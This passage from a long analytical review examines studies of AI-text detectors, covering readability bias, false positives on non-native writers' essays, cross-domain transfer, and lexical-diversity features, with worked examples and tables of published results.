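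The paper's general claim that detectors tend to misclassify easy text depends on one detector and one set of essays. In its appendix, F1 for the detector Binoculars fell from about 0.9 to 0.3 for both human and machine text as sentences got longer. This result goes against the claim, because longer sentences make a text harder by Flesch's formula.

Some of the paper's other results by style are hard to interpret because F1 depends on how many human and machine texts a band contains. Suppose a detector labels 80 percent of each kind correctly. With equal numbers, both F1 scores are 0.80. With 90 machine texts and 10 human ones, the same detector gets 0.88 for machine text and 0.44 for human text. The bands were not always balanced, and the one with the highest share of nouns had no human texts. When Doughman and colleagues sorted IDMGSP by sentence length, F1 rose for machine text and fell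 for human text. They attribute this to overfitting, but a changing balance could produce the same pattern. A changing balance less easily explains the result for adverbs, where F1 fell for both kinds, from 0.4 to zero for human text and from 0.6 to 0.3 for machine text.

### Reading level in place of authorship

A classifier can learn reading level instead of authorship if the machine texts in its training data cluster at one level and the human texts at another. *Detecting Effects of AI-Mediated Communication on Language Complexity and Sentiment* (2025) reports that AI-generated text tends to have more consistent sentence lengths and syllable counts than human writing, which is a reason to expect such clusters. In the 2023 Wikipedia corpus, many of ChatGPT's articles seem to have had a Reading Ease score between 50 and 60.

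Suppose that machine articles average 55 on a reading-ease score and human ones 45, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The best single threshold flags every article above 50. This rule is right 69 percent of the time, slightly better than the 63 and 65 percent that readability features achieved on generated text in 2023. The same rule would flag 98 percent of human articles for children and learners if those averaged 70, and would catch only 7 percent of a chatbot's articles if they averaged 35.

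Here is how the rule would treat a short entry in plain English:

"A volcano is an opening in the Earth's crust. Melted rock, ash and gas come out of it during an eruption. Some volcanoes have not erupted for thousands of years."

The entry has 30 words, 43 syllables and 3 sentences, so its Reading Ease is

206.835 − 1.015 × 10 − 84.6 × 1.433 = 75.4

and the rule flags it. Here is a denser version:

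"A volcano is a rupture in the crust of a planetary body through which molten rock, ash and gases escape during an eruption. Some volcanoes remain dormant for thousands of years."

This sentence has 33 words and 53 syllables and scores 37.5, so the rule labels it human. A person or a chatbot could have written either one.

A decision tree might avoid this mistake by flagging only the band of scores where the machine texts fall. But it would be right only by luck, because it has no plain human texts to learn from. Adding such texts to the training data is a better remedy, and the ten-sentence corpus suggests that it works. Even if all the human texts that its frequency-based classifier mislabeled came from Simple English Wikipedia, the false-positive rate for Simple English Wikipedia texts would be only about 3 percent.

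When a detector flags someone's writing, they may not be able to tell whether reading level was the reason. Ji, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts*, note that GPTZero shows users a text's readability, simplicity, average sentence length and three other measures, but doesn't explain how these affect its classification. In one of their examples, GPTZero rated all six measures "Medium" and classified the text as AI-written.

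### Learners of English

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) provided the best-known evidence of unfair false alarms in early 2023. The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61 percent of these essays as AI-written, compared with 5 percent of 88 essays by American eighth graders. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and only two of the 91 were flagged by none.

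The 18 essays had lower perplexity than the rest. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Optics & Photonics News that common English words give an essay a low perplexity score, which makes it likely to be flagged. To test this, the researchers had ChatGPT give the TOEFL essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, and the false-positive rate fell from 61 to 12 percent. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays raised their rate from 5 to 57 percent. The first result is more convincing, because the essays looked less machine-written after ChatGPT edited them. The detectors were partly right to flag the simplified American essays, since ChatGPT had reworded them.

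The two groups of writers also differed in age, country and assignment. Eighth graders presumably write simply too, yet the detectors rarely flagged them, so a low reading level can't be the whole explanation. The study mainly tested perplexity-based detectors and trained classifiers, most of them built on GPT-2, so it is weak evidence about detectors that count surface features. The tools it describes are also more than three years old.

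Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, repeated the comparison in Czech with three detectors: a simple classifier based on word weights, a Czech version of RoBERTa, and Plagramme, a commercial product. They also ran Plagramme on the English essays from 2023. These are the false-positive rates, in percent:

| Detector and essays | Non-native writers | Native school pupils |
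|---|---|---|
| Word weights, Czech | 8.7 | 6.2 |
| Czech RoBERTa, Czech | 32.6 | 37.7 |
| Plagramme, Czech | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Plagramme, English essays from 2023 | 23.1 | 0.0 |

They found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech, whose essays had higher perplexity than those of native pupils. A limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable, but spelling and grammar mistakes make it less predictable, and in Czech the mistakes had the larger effect. A smaller comparison of 29 essays by advanced learners with 29 by older native pupils showed no significant difference.

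An earlier version of the Czech RoBERTa appeared biased because of a formatting difference. It was 72 percent accurate on the native essays and 52 percent on the non-native ones, but the native essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces. Replacing them lowered the accuracy on native essays to 42 percent.

Plagramme flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, which is better than the 2023 result but still bad for English learners. Perplexity doesn't seem to be the reason, because it barely correlated with Plagramme's scores. The essays have been public since 2023, so a company could have used them to improve its product, and Plagramme might flag a higher share of new essays.

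Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared versions of the same document rather than documents by different writers. They took 135,389 documents by non-native speakers of English from an editing company and ran 13 detectors on them before and after a native speaker edited each one. For documents from before ChatGPT, false-positive rates on the unedited versions ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The extremes arose partly because the researchers put all the detectors' scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and used the same threshold of 0.5 for every detector.

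Editing a person's English can either cause a false alarm or prevent one. In the study, it lowered the false-positive rate of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7 to 7.6 percent, but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a language model's word probabilities, from 25.2 to 31.6 percent. Reading level explains little of this effect. In a sample of 6,000 documents, the average Flesch-Kincaid grade barely changed, from 14.5 to 14.4, and changes in sentence length were almost uncorrelated with changes in the detectors' scores. The study included no native writers, so it can't show whether learners are falsely flagged more often.

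Large writing tests offer better conditions for a detector. Jiang, a research scientist at the testing organization ETS, reports accuracy close to 100 percent in identifying ChatGPT's essays for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, considers reliable detection unsolved in open settings but more tractable in standardized tests, because the prompts are fixed, the examinees are supervised and many genuine human essays are available. A testing organization can include essays by non-native speakers in the training data and measure how often the detector wrongly flags such essays before using it. This would be much harder on Wikipedia, where writing is unsupervised and an editor's first language is usually unknown.

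### Asking a model for a given level

If detectors respond to reading level, asking a chatbot for simpler or more advanced English should change how often they detect its text. In the closest test, *Who Writes What*, Li and Wan (2025) had 12 language models write essays as students at a given level of English. The levels ranged from A2 (elementary) to B2 (upper intermediate) on the CEFR, the European scale of language proficiency, plus native speaker. The human texts were 5,138 student essays, mostly by Asian learners of English.

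CEFR level affected the accuracy of all ten detectors, but in different directions. From A2 to B2, accuracy fell from 65 to 56 percent for a RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 texts and rose from 79 to 83 percent for DetectGPT, which uses word probabilities. Binoculars stayed at about 95 percent for all learner levels but fell to 90 percent for native speakers. These figures combine human and machine texts, with 12 machine essays for every human one, so they mostly measure how much machine text the detectors caught and can't show which students were falsely flagged more often. A CEFR level is also not a readability score, and a model may not write at the requested level.

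Changing the vocabulary can matter much more. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT revise its own essays in a more literary style, detectors from 2023 missed most of the revised essays.

Human readers also use readability as a clue, and it misleads them. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by a model. They tended to assume the easier text was the human one, but they found the human text easier to read in only about 30 percent of pairs. Those who received feedback on their answers partly unlearned this assumption.

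## Carrying detectors over to new domains and models

The score of Doughman and colleagues' detector fell by more than a third when they moved it from abstracts to student essays. Essays differ from abstracts in reading level, subject and purpose, so finding the cause of the drop requires changing one of these at a time. *MAGE* (2023), a benchmark for such tests, combines ten collections of human text, each treated as a domain, with text from 27 language models in seven families. One collection consists of Wikipedia paragraphs, and the others include news, reviews, stories and scientific abstracts. *MAGE* trained Longformer, a language model for long documents, on all of this text, then retrained it without one model family or one domain and tested it on the family or domain left out.

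| Longformer's training data | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains and families | 17% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Without the tested family | 17% | 10% | 0.95 |
| Without the tested domain | 62% | 1% | 0.93 |

New models and new domains cause different mistakes. A new model changes only the machine texts, so Longformer missed more of them while its false-positive rate stayed the same. A new domain also changes the human texts, and Longformer misclassified most unfamiliar human writing as machine-written. Its AUC of 0.93 means it still usually scored machine texts higher than human ones, so the main problem was the threshold. Resetting the threshold with 0.1 percent of the texts from the tested domains, only four texts in one case, cut the false-positive rate back to 17 percent, but Longformer then missed about 20 percent of the machine texts.

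### Three features out of 284

In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier that counts surface features would carry over better than Longformer, which doesn't count them. They added three newer models to the benchmark, bringing the total to thirty, and used only prompts that give the model the first 30 words of a human text to continue. Their classifier is a linear support vector machine, which, like logistic regression, adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold.

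The 284 features fall into eleven groups, which cover grammar, names and emotional words, among other things. The readability group contains only Flesch Reading Ease and the total number of syllables. The lexical richness group contains the type-token ratio, lexical density and the number of words in a text that occur nowhere else in the data.

On familiar domains and models, the classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.83, against 0.91 for Longformer. El Attar and colleagues then tested both on four new domains with machine text by GPT-4 and the much newer GPT-5.6, where the classifier scored 0.81 and Longformer 0.70. Their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.88 and 0.89, so the classifier's lead came mostly from a better-placed threshold. Its results also varied widely between domains. On news it scored at least 0.98 with either model, and on dialogues less than 0.50. GPT-5.6 was harder to detect overall,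 with an AUC of 0.84 against 0.92 for GPT-4.

To see which features mattered, the researchers removed one group at a time and retrained the classifier. They also tried lexical richness alone.

| Features | Familiar domains and models | New domains and models |
|---|---|---|
| All 284 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Without lexical richness | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Without parts of speech | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Without readability | 0.83 | 0.81 |
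| Without word forms (tense, number and so on) | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Lexical richness alone | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The three lexical richness features did better on new text by themselves than with the other 281 features, which evidently included many patterns that held in the training domains but misled the classifier elsewhere. Removing the readability features made no difference in either setting, but this test measures only what the remaining features can't replace, and counts of long words and sentences are fairly good substitutes for Reading Ease.

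I suspect that differences in text length explain much of the lexical richness result. In one printed example, a human football report has 978 words and a type-token ratio of 0.28, while a LLaMA model's version has 160 words and a ratio of 0.68. Length alone would make these ratios differ a good deal, even if the same person had written both texts. The number of words found nowhere else also depends on length, and El Attar and colleagues did not cut the texts to a common length. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because lexical diversity stayed important when Shan and colleagues controlled for length.

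### Wikipedia paragraphs

Wikipedia paragraphs were the hardest domain for the classifier. When the training data included them, it scored 0.80, tied with restaurant and shop reviews for the lowest score of the ten domains. It scored 0.66 when they were left out, and averaged 0.43 when the tested model family was left out too, in each case the lowest score of any domain.

Lexical richness was of almost no use on Wikipedia text. Removing it lowered the score by 0.2 points when the classifier had trained on Wikipedia paragraphs and by 2 points when it hadn't, compared with 28 points for one of the news collections. This fits the suspicion about length, because Wikipedia's paragraphs averaged 92 words in Mindner and colleagues' corpus, so a human paragraph can't easily be six times as long as a model's continuation. The machine versions in the printed examples also keep the 30 human words the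 model started from, which would be about a third of a paragraph that size.

The 0.43 score depends on the mix of texts, which makes it less alarming. When the researchers held out one model family, the machine texts came only from that family, but the test apparently still included all the human texts in the domain. That would be about six human paragraphs for every machine one. The errors must be mostly false positives, because if they were mostly missed machine texts, the human half of the average would stay high and the score wouldn't be so low.

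Suppose a detector flags 61 percent of the Wikipedia paragraphs as machine-written and misses 3 percent of the machine texts. Its macro-F1 would be 0.66 on the evenly mixed test and would average 0.44 on the seven one-family tests, almost exactly the published scores. The unfamiliar model family therefore seems to have added very little difficulty. The main problem seems to be one that already appeared on the evenly mixed test, where a detector that had never seen encyclopedia text flagged well over half of the Wikipedia paragraphs.

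The same arithmetic changes how to read the scores for model families in general. The next table gives the classifier's published score on each family when that family was left out of training. The last column gives the score a single detector would get if it flagged 31 percent of human texts and missed 3 percent of machine texts in every case. I chose those rates to fit the published average accuracy of 73 percent.

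| Held-out family | Models in it | Published macro-F1 | Fixed detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA | 6 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| FLAN-T5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| BigScience | 3 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| GLM | 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| EleutherAI | 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The published ranking follows the number of models in each family, and so the number of machine texts in each test. The last place of EleutherAI's models is therefore weak evidence that their style is unusually hard to recognize.

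### Relating lost accuracy to shifts in style

Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, looked for the reasons behind such losses. They took 3,000 human texts from each of four domains (research abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions) and had seven language models write on the same topics with six kinds of prompt, which gave 504,000 machine texts. They trained two other language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, as detectors, separately for each combination of domain, generating model and prompt. They then tested each detector on machine texts that differed from its training texts in only one of these three respects.

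The detectors don't compute linguistic features. The researchers computed 80 of them separately and checked whether changes in a feature went along with changes in accuracy. For one feature, such as the share of passive verbs, the method works like this:

1. Measure the gap between human and machine texts in the training data. If passives make up 3 percent of the words in human abstracts and 2 percent in the machine ones, the gap is 1 point.
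2. Measure the same gap in the test data. If the figures for news are 1 and 1.5 percent, the gap is −0.5.
3. Subtract the second gap from the first. The shift from abstracts to news is 1.5.
4. Pair this shift with the accuracy on news of the detector trained on abstracts.
5. Do this for every pair of training and test conditions, and compute the correlation between the shifts and the accuracies.

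Xia and colleagues report the correlation without its sign, so a reader can't tell whether a larger shift went with lower or higher accuracy. The published formula does keep the sign of the shift, which in the example is −1.5 from news back to abstracts. If accuracy falls by the same amount in both directions, the two cases cancel out and the correlation is zero, however much the change in passives lowered accuracy. A feature can correlate with accuracy only if transfer works better in one direction than in the other, so a low correlation is poor evidence that a feature is harmless.

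These are some of the correlations, for DeBERTa first and RoBERTa second:

| Feature | New prompt | New model | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunning fog | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.31 | 0.23 / 0.26 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.25 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.25 |
| Passive voice | 0.11 / 0.05 | 0.28 / 0.22 | 0.30 / 0.29 |
| Past tense | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.42 / 0.32 | 0.03 / 0.05 |
| The pronoun "it" | 0.03 / 0.08 | 0.24 / 0.39 | 0.18 / 0.12 |
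| Lexical diversity, adjusted for length | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.31 / 0.33 | 0.10 / 0.10 |

The strongest correlation in the table, 0.42 for past tense, accounts for about 17 percent of the variation in accuracy between models. Readability correlates moderately with the loss in accuracy when the model or domain changes, but hardly at all when the prompt changes. Passive voice has the highest correlation for new domains, and the researchers suggest that abstracts are poor training data because they contain so many passives.

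That suggestion is tentative, because with 80 features, a few will correlate with accuracy by chance. When Xia and colleagues applied a strict correction for this, no feature remained significant for new domains, while for new models 15 did with DeBERTa and 28 with RoBERTa. Part of this difference comes from the amount of data. Each detector type had 112 accuracy values for domains, 196 for models and 1,008 for prompts, and a correlation of 0.30 would fail the correction with 112 values but pass with 196. The domain experiment was too small to single out a feature, so its result doesn't show that no single feature matters.

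Narrower comparisons gave stronger correlations. For reviews by a Llama model, the number of short sentences correlated with accuracy across prompts at 0.74 for DeBERTa and 0.76 for RoBERTa. Each of these comparisons has only 36 accuracies, and picking the best of 80 features would often give a correlation of about 0.4 by chance. Many of the weaker correlations in the study therefore mean little, but the two above 0.7 are less likely to be due to chance.

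### Rebuilding a competition winner

Neither study settles whether surface features add anything to a detector that already uses predictability. *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) comes closer. It rebuilds the system that won the English half of AuTexTification, the competition on unfamiliar domains where Przystalski and colleagues' grammatical features did no better than chance.

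The winning system used several versions of GPT-2. For each word, it recorded the probability of that word, the probability of the most likely word, and how widely the probability was spread across possible words. A small neural network then processed these numbers in order, which keeps more information than a single perplexity score. The original team had combined this with a trained RoBERTa, and in one version also with word frequencies and markers of grammar mistakes. The table gives the macro-F1 for telling human from machine text in English.

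| Version | Published in 2023 | Released code, rerun | New implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability only | not given | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Predictability and RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Both, with word frequency and grammar | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The exact scores did not reproduce. The original team's code fell 11 points short of the winning result, and the new implementation beat one published score by 7 points. Skurla and colleagues found several likely causes. The 2023 paper describes a random split for validation, but the code splits the texts by topic. The code also lacks the paper's rule for when to stop training. Two Spanish language models were no longer available, and the original team had never published the full list of linguistic features.

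The benefit of adding word frequency and grammar features also did not replicate in English. These features added 7 points in the original paper, but the new implementation averaged 0.79 over three runs both with and without them. The standard deviation between runs was up to 0.08, which is larger than the original gain. The simplest version, which used only predictability, did best in both the rerun and the new implementation.

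Skurla and colleagues then added 26 style features, including lexical diversity, sentence length, punctuation and the two Flesch scores. They gave them to a random forest, first together with the original linguistic features and then with the predictability network's output as well. These are averages over three runs:

| Features in the random forest | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Original linguistic features | 0.409 | 0.502 |
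| With 26 style features | 0.427 | 0.527 |
| Original features and predictability | 0.875 | 0.770 |
| With 26 style features | 0.877 | 0.779 |
| The same, with newer language models for predictability | 0.889 | 0.867 |

The gains from the style features are all smaller than the normal variation between runs. Without the predictability scores, the English forest scored below 0.50, the score expected from random guessing, even with all 26 style features added. Removing the two readability scores from that forest lowered its score by 1.1 points in English and raised it by 0.5 points in Spanish. In the final combined version, shuffling the predictability scores lowered macro-F1 by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.035 for lexical diversity and 0.001 for readability.

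Predictability may not work this well against current chatbots. The competition's machine texts came from BLOOM and GPT-3 models, and one of the newer language models in the last row is also a BLOOM model. A detector of ChatGPT's articles has no language model so closely related to the generator. GPT-2 alone still gave 0.875 in English, so this advantage matters more for the Spanish result.

### Prompt, model and domain compared

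The table shows the losses as percentages. The scores are average recall for Longformer, accuracy for RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and macro-F1 for the other two. Only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Detector | New prompt | New model | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | not isolated | 91 to 87 | 91 to 68 |
| 284 linguistic features | 99 to 87 | 74 to 62 | 90 to 80 |
| RoBERTa and DeBERTa | mostly small, but 80–89 with one prompt | mostly small, larger for Llama | as low as 57 |
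| Predictability with multilingual DeBERTa, newer models, English | not tested | not tested | 96 to 83 |

Performance drops most in a new domain for Longformer and for Xia and colleagues' detectors. The 57 percent for Xia and colleagues' detectors comes from training on abstracts and testing on news; those trained on reviews or answers did better on news. Skurla and colleagues' updated system, which uses a multilingual DeBERTa instead of RoBERTa, lost 13 points in English. A new domain is the only plausible cause, because the same six models wrote the machine texts for training and testing.

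The exception is the classifier with 284 features, which lost slightly more from new models than from new domains. I don't think this contradicts the other results. The 74 in that row is for classifiers that specialized in a single family and the 62 is for general ones, so part of the drop comes from giving up specialization. The small number of machine texts in each of these tests exaggerates the drop further. Measured by AUC, which doesn't depend on the mix of texts, the losses are small and about equal, at 2.8 points for new models and 2.2 for new domains.

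Prompts are the least certain of the three. In Xia and colleagues' study, the difficult prompt showed the model three human texts as examples. Examples may help a model imitate people better, but this prompt's template also gave no target length, while the plain prompt's did. In one printed case, DeepSeek produced a different kind of document, a long structured summary of a physics paper instead of the abstract the task called for. The summary never used the word "we", which is common in real abstracts.

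El Attar and colleagues tested the effect of changing prompts in a small trial on one domain, arguments from an online debating forum. When they trained on direct replies to a post and tested on continuations of human comments, using OpenAI and LLaMA models for both, macro-F1 fell from 99 to 87. In the opposite direction, a classifier trained on continuations by all thirty models detected only 26 percent of the machine replies. One trained on just the OpenAI and LLaMA continuations detected 90 percent, but that test left out replies by Mistral's model. The researchers conclude that matching the models in the training and test data matters more than matching the prompts. The results also suggest that adding more models to the training data can make a detector worse, at least if it is limited to weighted sums.

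The studies agree more on how individual features rank than on how much they matter. Both El Attar and Skurla find lexical diversity or richness the most useful group of stylistic features. On English text, removing it lowers performance by 14 points in El Attar's study, which tested familiar domains, and by 2.5 points in Skurla's, which tested new ones. AuTexTification's organizers had trimmed human and machine texts to similar lengths, which would explain much of the difference.

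Whether a varied vocabulary indicates human or machine text is less consistent. It made Skurla and colleagues' forest more likely to classify a text as machine-written, and El Attar's printed news examples point the same way. In 2023, however, Guo and colleagues found many more different words in human answers than in ChatGPT's. But they counted words over the whole collection, and a chatbot can vary its words within each text while using much the same vocabulary in all of them. The direction also depends on the generator. When Skurla and colleagues trained the forest to identify which model wrote a text, high diversity counted in favor of three of the six models and against the other three.

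Detectors also differ on whether harder text suggests a human or a machine. Skurla and colleagues' forest treated harder text as a sign of a machine, whereas Doughman and colleagues' detector tended to misclassify easy-to-read human essays as machine text. The difference probably comes from the training data. Many of the forest's human examples were tweets, which are short and plain, while the other detector was trained on research abstracts, where human writing is dense. The forest's rule also doesn't hold for machine writing in general, since without predictability as a feature, the forest did worse than guessing on English reviews and news.

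## AI writing and AI editing told apart by fourteen features

The transfer studies leave open which features keep their meaning when both the domain and the model change. Shan and colleagues took up this question in August 2026, using about 1,000 human texts from each of five domains: Wikipedia, wikiHow, research abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. Eight open-weight language models each wrote about 1,000 texts per domain, bringing the total with the human texts to about 45,000.

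Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, had collected the human Wikipedia articles from the March 2022 version of the site, keeping only those with more than 1,000 characters. Shan and colleagues reused that study's prompts, so for a Wikipedia article the models received only a title and a minimum length of 250 words. The sample prompt for research abstracts instead contains a human abstract and asks the model to rephrase it, so some of the "generated" abstracts may be AI-rephrased text.

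The classifier is a logistic regression on fourteen features. In each of ten runs, it trained on 80 percent of a sample with equal numbers of human and machine texts and labeled the rest. The split was random and didn't group texts by title, but this matters less than in earlier studies because none of the features records which words a text uses.

The classifier was 93.0 percent accurate on Wikipedia articles, making about 28 mistakes in 400 test articles. Lexical diversity mattered most: shuffling its values lowered accuracy by 21 points, compared with 13 for word entropy and 5 for burstiness (the unevenness of the word frequencies). The shares of punctuation and of long words mattered slightly less than burstiness. Shuffling Gunning fog lowered accuracy by 3 points, while shuffling Linsear Write, the other readability index in the set, had no effect. Gunning fog may look less useful than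 it is because it overlaps with sentence length and the share of long words.

Entropy and burstiness both count toward a verdict of "machine", although an even use of words raises entropy and an uneven use raises burstiness. This is possible because each weight applies with the other thirteen features held constant, so a positive weight on burstiness doesn't establish that generated texts are burstier on average. The researchers do report averages for diversity and entropy. Over all five domains, the generated texts were two standard deviations above the human ones on diversity and one above on entropy.

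### Results for each model

Shan and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each model, and for each combination of model and domain. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Model | All five domains | Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Gemma 12B | 98.2 | 98.4 |
| Gemma 27B | 98.1 | 98.6 |
| Llama 8B | 97.8 | 96.5 |
| Llama 70B | 95.4 | 95.3 |
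| Qwen 72B | 92.5 | 94.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.5 | 89.9 |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Except in the Gemma family, the larger model was harder to detect, with the biggest difference in GPT-OSS. The paper describes all eight models as trained to follow instructions, but the version names it lists for the two Qwen models are those of base models, which only continue a text. A base model can easily drift off the task, so the 99.1 percent for Qwen 7B may not apply to the Qwen chatbot.

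The detector did worse on GPT-OSS 120B in the mixed test than in any single domain. The five separate classifiers scored between 84 and 96 percent, averaging 90, while a single classifier for all five domains scored 79.5. A weighted sum has one set of weights and one threshold, and the best values for abstracts are evidently not the best for stories.

The Wikipedia column averages 96.5 percent, but each of those classifiers covered only one model, known in advance. An editor who finds a suspicious article doesn't know which model wrote it, if any. The 93.0 percent comes from a classifier that covered all eight models, which is closer to the editor's situation.

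Accuracy was lower for two commercial models, at 82.1 percent for Google's Gemini-3-Flash and 78.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. These figures come from a smaller test, with 2,500 texts per model instead of about 5,000, and another small test in the same paper suggests that they aren't comparable with the table. In that test, the researchers had Llama 8B write 1,000 new texts to check the effect of sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. At the temperature used in the main experiment, accuracy was 80.7 percent, 17 points below Llama 8B's figure in the table.

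A shortage of training data can't explain that drop, because the Wikipedia classifier for Llama 8B also had only about 1,000 machine texts yet reached 96.5 percent. Shan and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures but don't explain why the gap is so large. Whatever lowered the score for Llama 8B may also have lowered the scores for the commercial models. If so, the commercial models might be no harder to detect than the open ones. Neither commercial model has separate Wikipedia results.

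Lexical diversity was the most important feature for Gemini-3-Flash but the fourth most important for GPT-5.4-mini, behind the share of consonants, Gunning fog and the share of vowels. The vowel and consonant shares are measured against all characters, so they fall when a text has more digits, spaces or formatting marks. They may therefore reflect layout rather than style.

### What the length controls rule out

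A human Wikipedia article can run to thousands of words, while a model that has to write at least 250 may stop soon after. This difference in length alone would raise the model's type-token ratio. Shan and colleagues ran three checks for this effect on the five domains together.

Removing the word and sentence counts from the features lowered accuracy only from 91.7 to 91.0 percent, so the classifier didn't need these direct measures of length. But this is a weak control for length, because the type-token ratio still depends on it.

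Dividing the texts into four equal groups by length is a better test of whether diversity is merely a stand-in for length. Diversity was the most important feature in all four groups, and accuracy stayed between 90 and 95 percent. A stand-in for length should have been of little use among texts of similar length. The shortest and longest groups can still cover a wide range of lengths, especially since the models had to stop at 1,024 tokens and the human writers had no such limit. The two middle groups are therefore the best evidence, and shuffling diversity lowered accuracy by 36 and 22 points there. Entropy mattered most in the shorter texts and less in the longest group.

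The last check removed the longest tenth of the texts by each model and by people. Accuracy fell only from 91.7 to 91.6 percent, so a few rambling outputs near the token limit could not have produced the result.

The three checks make it very unlikely that length explains the whole difference in diversity, but they don't show how much of it length explains, and they don't cover Wikipedia separately. Cutting every article to its first 250 words and counting again would have settled both points.

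The researchers may also have measured importance differently from how the paper describes. In the group of shortest texts, shuffling diversity reportedly lowered accuracy by 44.9 points, from 93 to 48 percent, which is no better than guessing. The paper describes retraining the classifier after the shuffling, but a retrained classifier should do much better than that with entropy, burstiness and eleven other features intact. A drop this large suggests the usual method, which involves no retraining. If so, the importance figures, including the 21 points for Wikipedia, exaggerate how much accuracy a classifier would lose without the feature, though they are still good enough for ranking the features.

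### Steady features and unsteady ones

Lexical diversity was the most consistently important feature, ranking in the top five in 13 of the 14 main tests, while entropy did so in 12. The exception for diversity was GPT-OSS 120B, the hardest model to detect, where shuffling its values made no difference.

To see whether the ranking depended on any one model or domain, Shan and colleagues left out each of the eight models in turn, and then each of the five domains. Diversity and entropy stayed near the top throughout. The rankings from different rounds had an average correlation of 0.92 when a model was left out and 0.83 when a domain was. These correlations are high partly because the rounds overlap, since any two rounds that each leave out one model still share six of the eight. When they compared classifiers trained on a single domain or a single model, the median correlation between rankings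 was only 0.43.

In each of these rounds, the researchers left out one model and tested the classifier only on the others. This measures how stable the weights are, not how well the detector would handle an unfamiliar model.

The signs of the weights are more informative. Ten of the fourteen features, including diversity, entropy and burstiness, kept the same sign in all thirteen rounds. The other four, including several measures of readability and sentence structure, sometimes switched. Depending on the mix of training texts, a text that was harder to read could count as evidence of either a machine or a human writer.

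### Is machine vocabulary more varied or less?

In every round of the 2026 study, greater lexical diversity counted as evidence of machine involvement. Most earlier research reported the opposite. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) found that studies "almost universally" describe machine text as much less varied, and it names seven such studies and two exceptions. The results could differ because of the diversity measure, the text length or the models.

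Some of the earlier studies, including that of Guo and colleagues, pooled many texts before counting distinct words. *ChatGPT as a commenter to the news* (2023) pooled all the comments on each news article. For the first article it lists, the human comments scored 14.4 on a type-token ratio adjusted for length, and those by GPT-3.5 scored between 8.7 and 9.8. Pooling lowers a model's score when it uses the same words in every text. Suppose each of ten texts has 150 words, of which 100 are distinct, giving each a type-token ratio of 0.67. If all ten use the same 100 words, the pooled ratio is 0.07. A group of people with different interests and habits will nearly always score higher than a single model on the pooled measure.

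The M4 collection is the most useful case because Shan and colleagues sampled from its human Wikipedia articles. Wang and colleagues concluded that people used a richer vocabulary than ChatGPT. In about 3,000 articles from each, the human articles contained 144,523 different words and ChatGPT's contained 45,275. The average human article had 334 different words, compared with 158 for ChatGPT.

These are raw counts, and the human articles were longer. The average human article had 683 different pairs of adjacent words, so it must have had at least 684 words, since a text has one fewer pair than it has words. ChatGPT's average article had 274 different pairs, so it must have had at least 275 words. Dividing the number of different words by these minimum lengths gives a type-token ratio of at most 334 / 684 = 0.49 for the human articles and 158 / 275 = 0.57 for ChatGPT's. The human ratio is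 probably further below its limit, because longer texts repeat more pairs. The human articles therefore look more varied by raw count and ChatGPT's look more varied by ratio, probably because of the difference in length.

This also means that ChatGPT's text probably did not have the higher entropy in 2023. A text with 158 different words has an entropy of at most log₂ 158 = 7.3 bits, which it reaches only if every word appears equally often. With 334 different words, the maximum is 8.4 bits. Length is therefore a weaker explanation for the newer models' higher entropy than for their higher type-token ratio.

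Separating length from style requires a measure that doesn't depend on length. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, slid a window of 50 words along each text and averaged the number of different words inside it. They compared essays by 240 people, half of them non-native speakers of English, with 30 essays from each of four OpenAI models, all answering the same question. The first two columns below are averages from their published results, and the ratio is one divided by the other.

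| Writers | Words | Different words | Type-token ratio | Different words per 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 273 | 131 | 0.48 | 38.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 468 | 213 | 0.46 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4 | 543 | 263 | 0.49 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 350 | 207 | 0.59 | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 501 | 313 | 0.63 | 45.0 |

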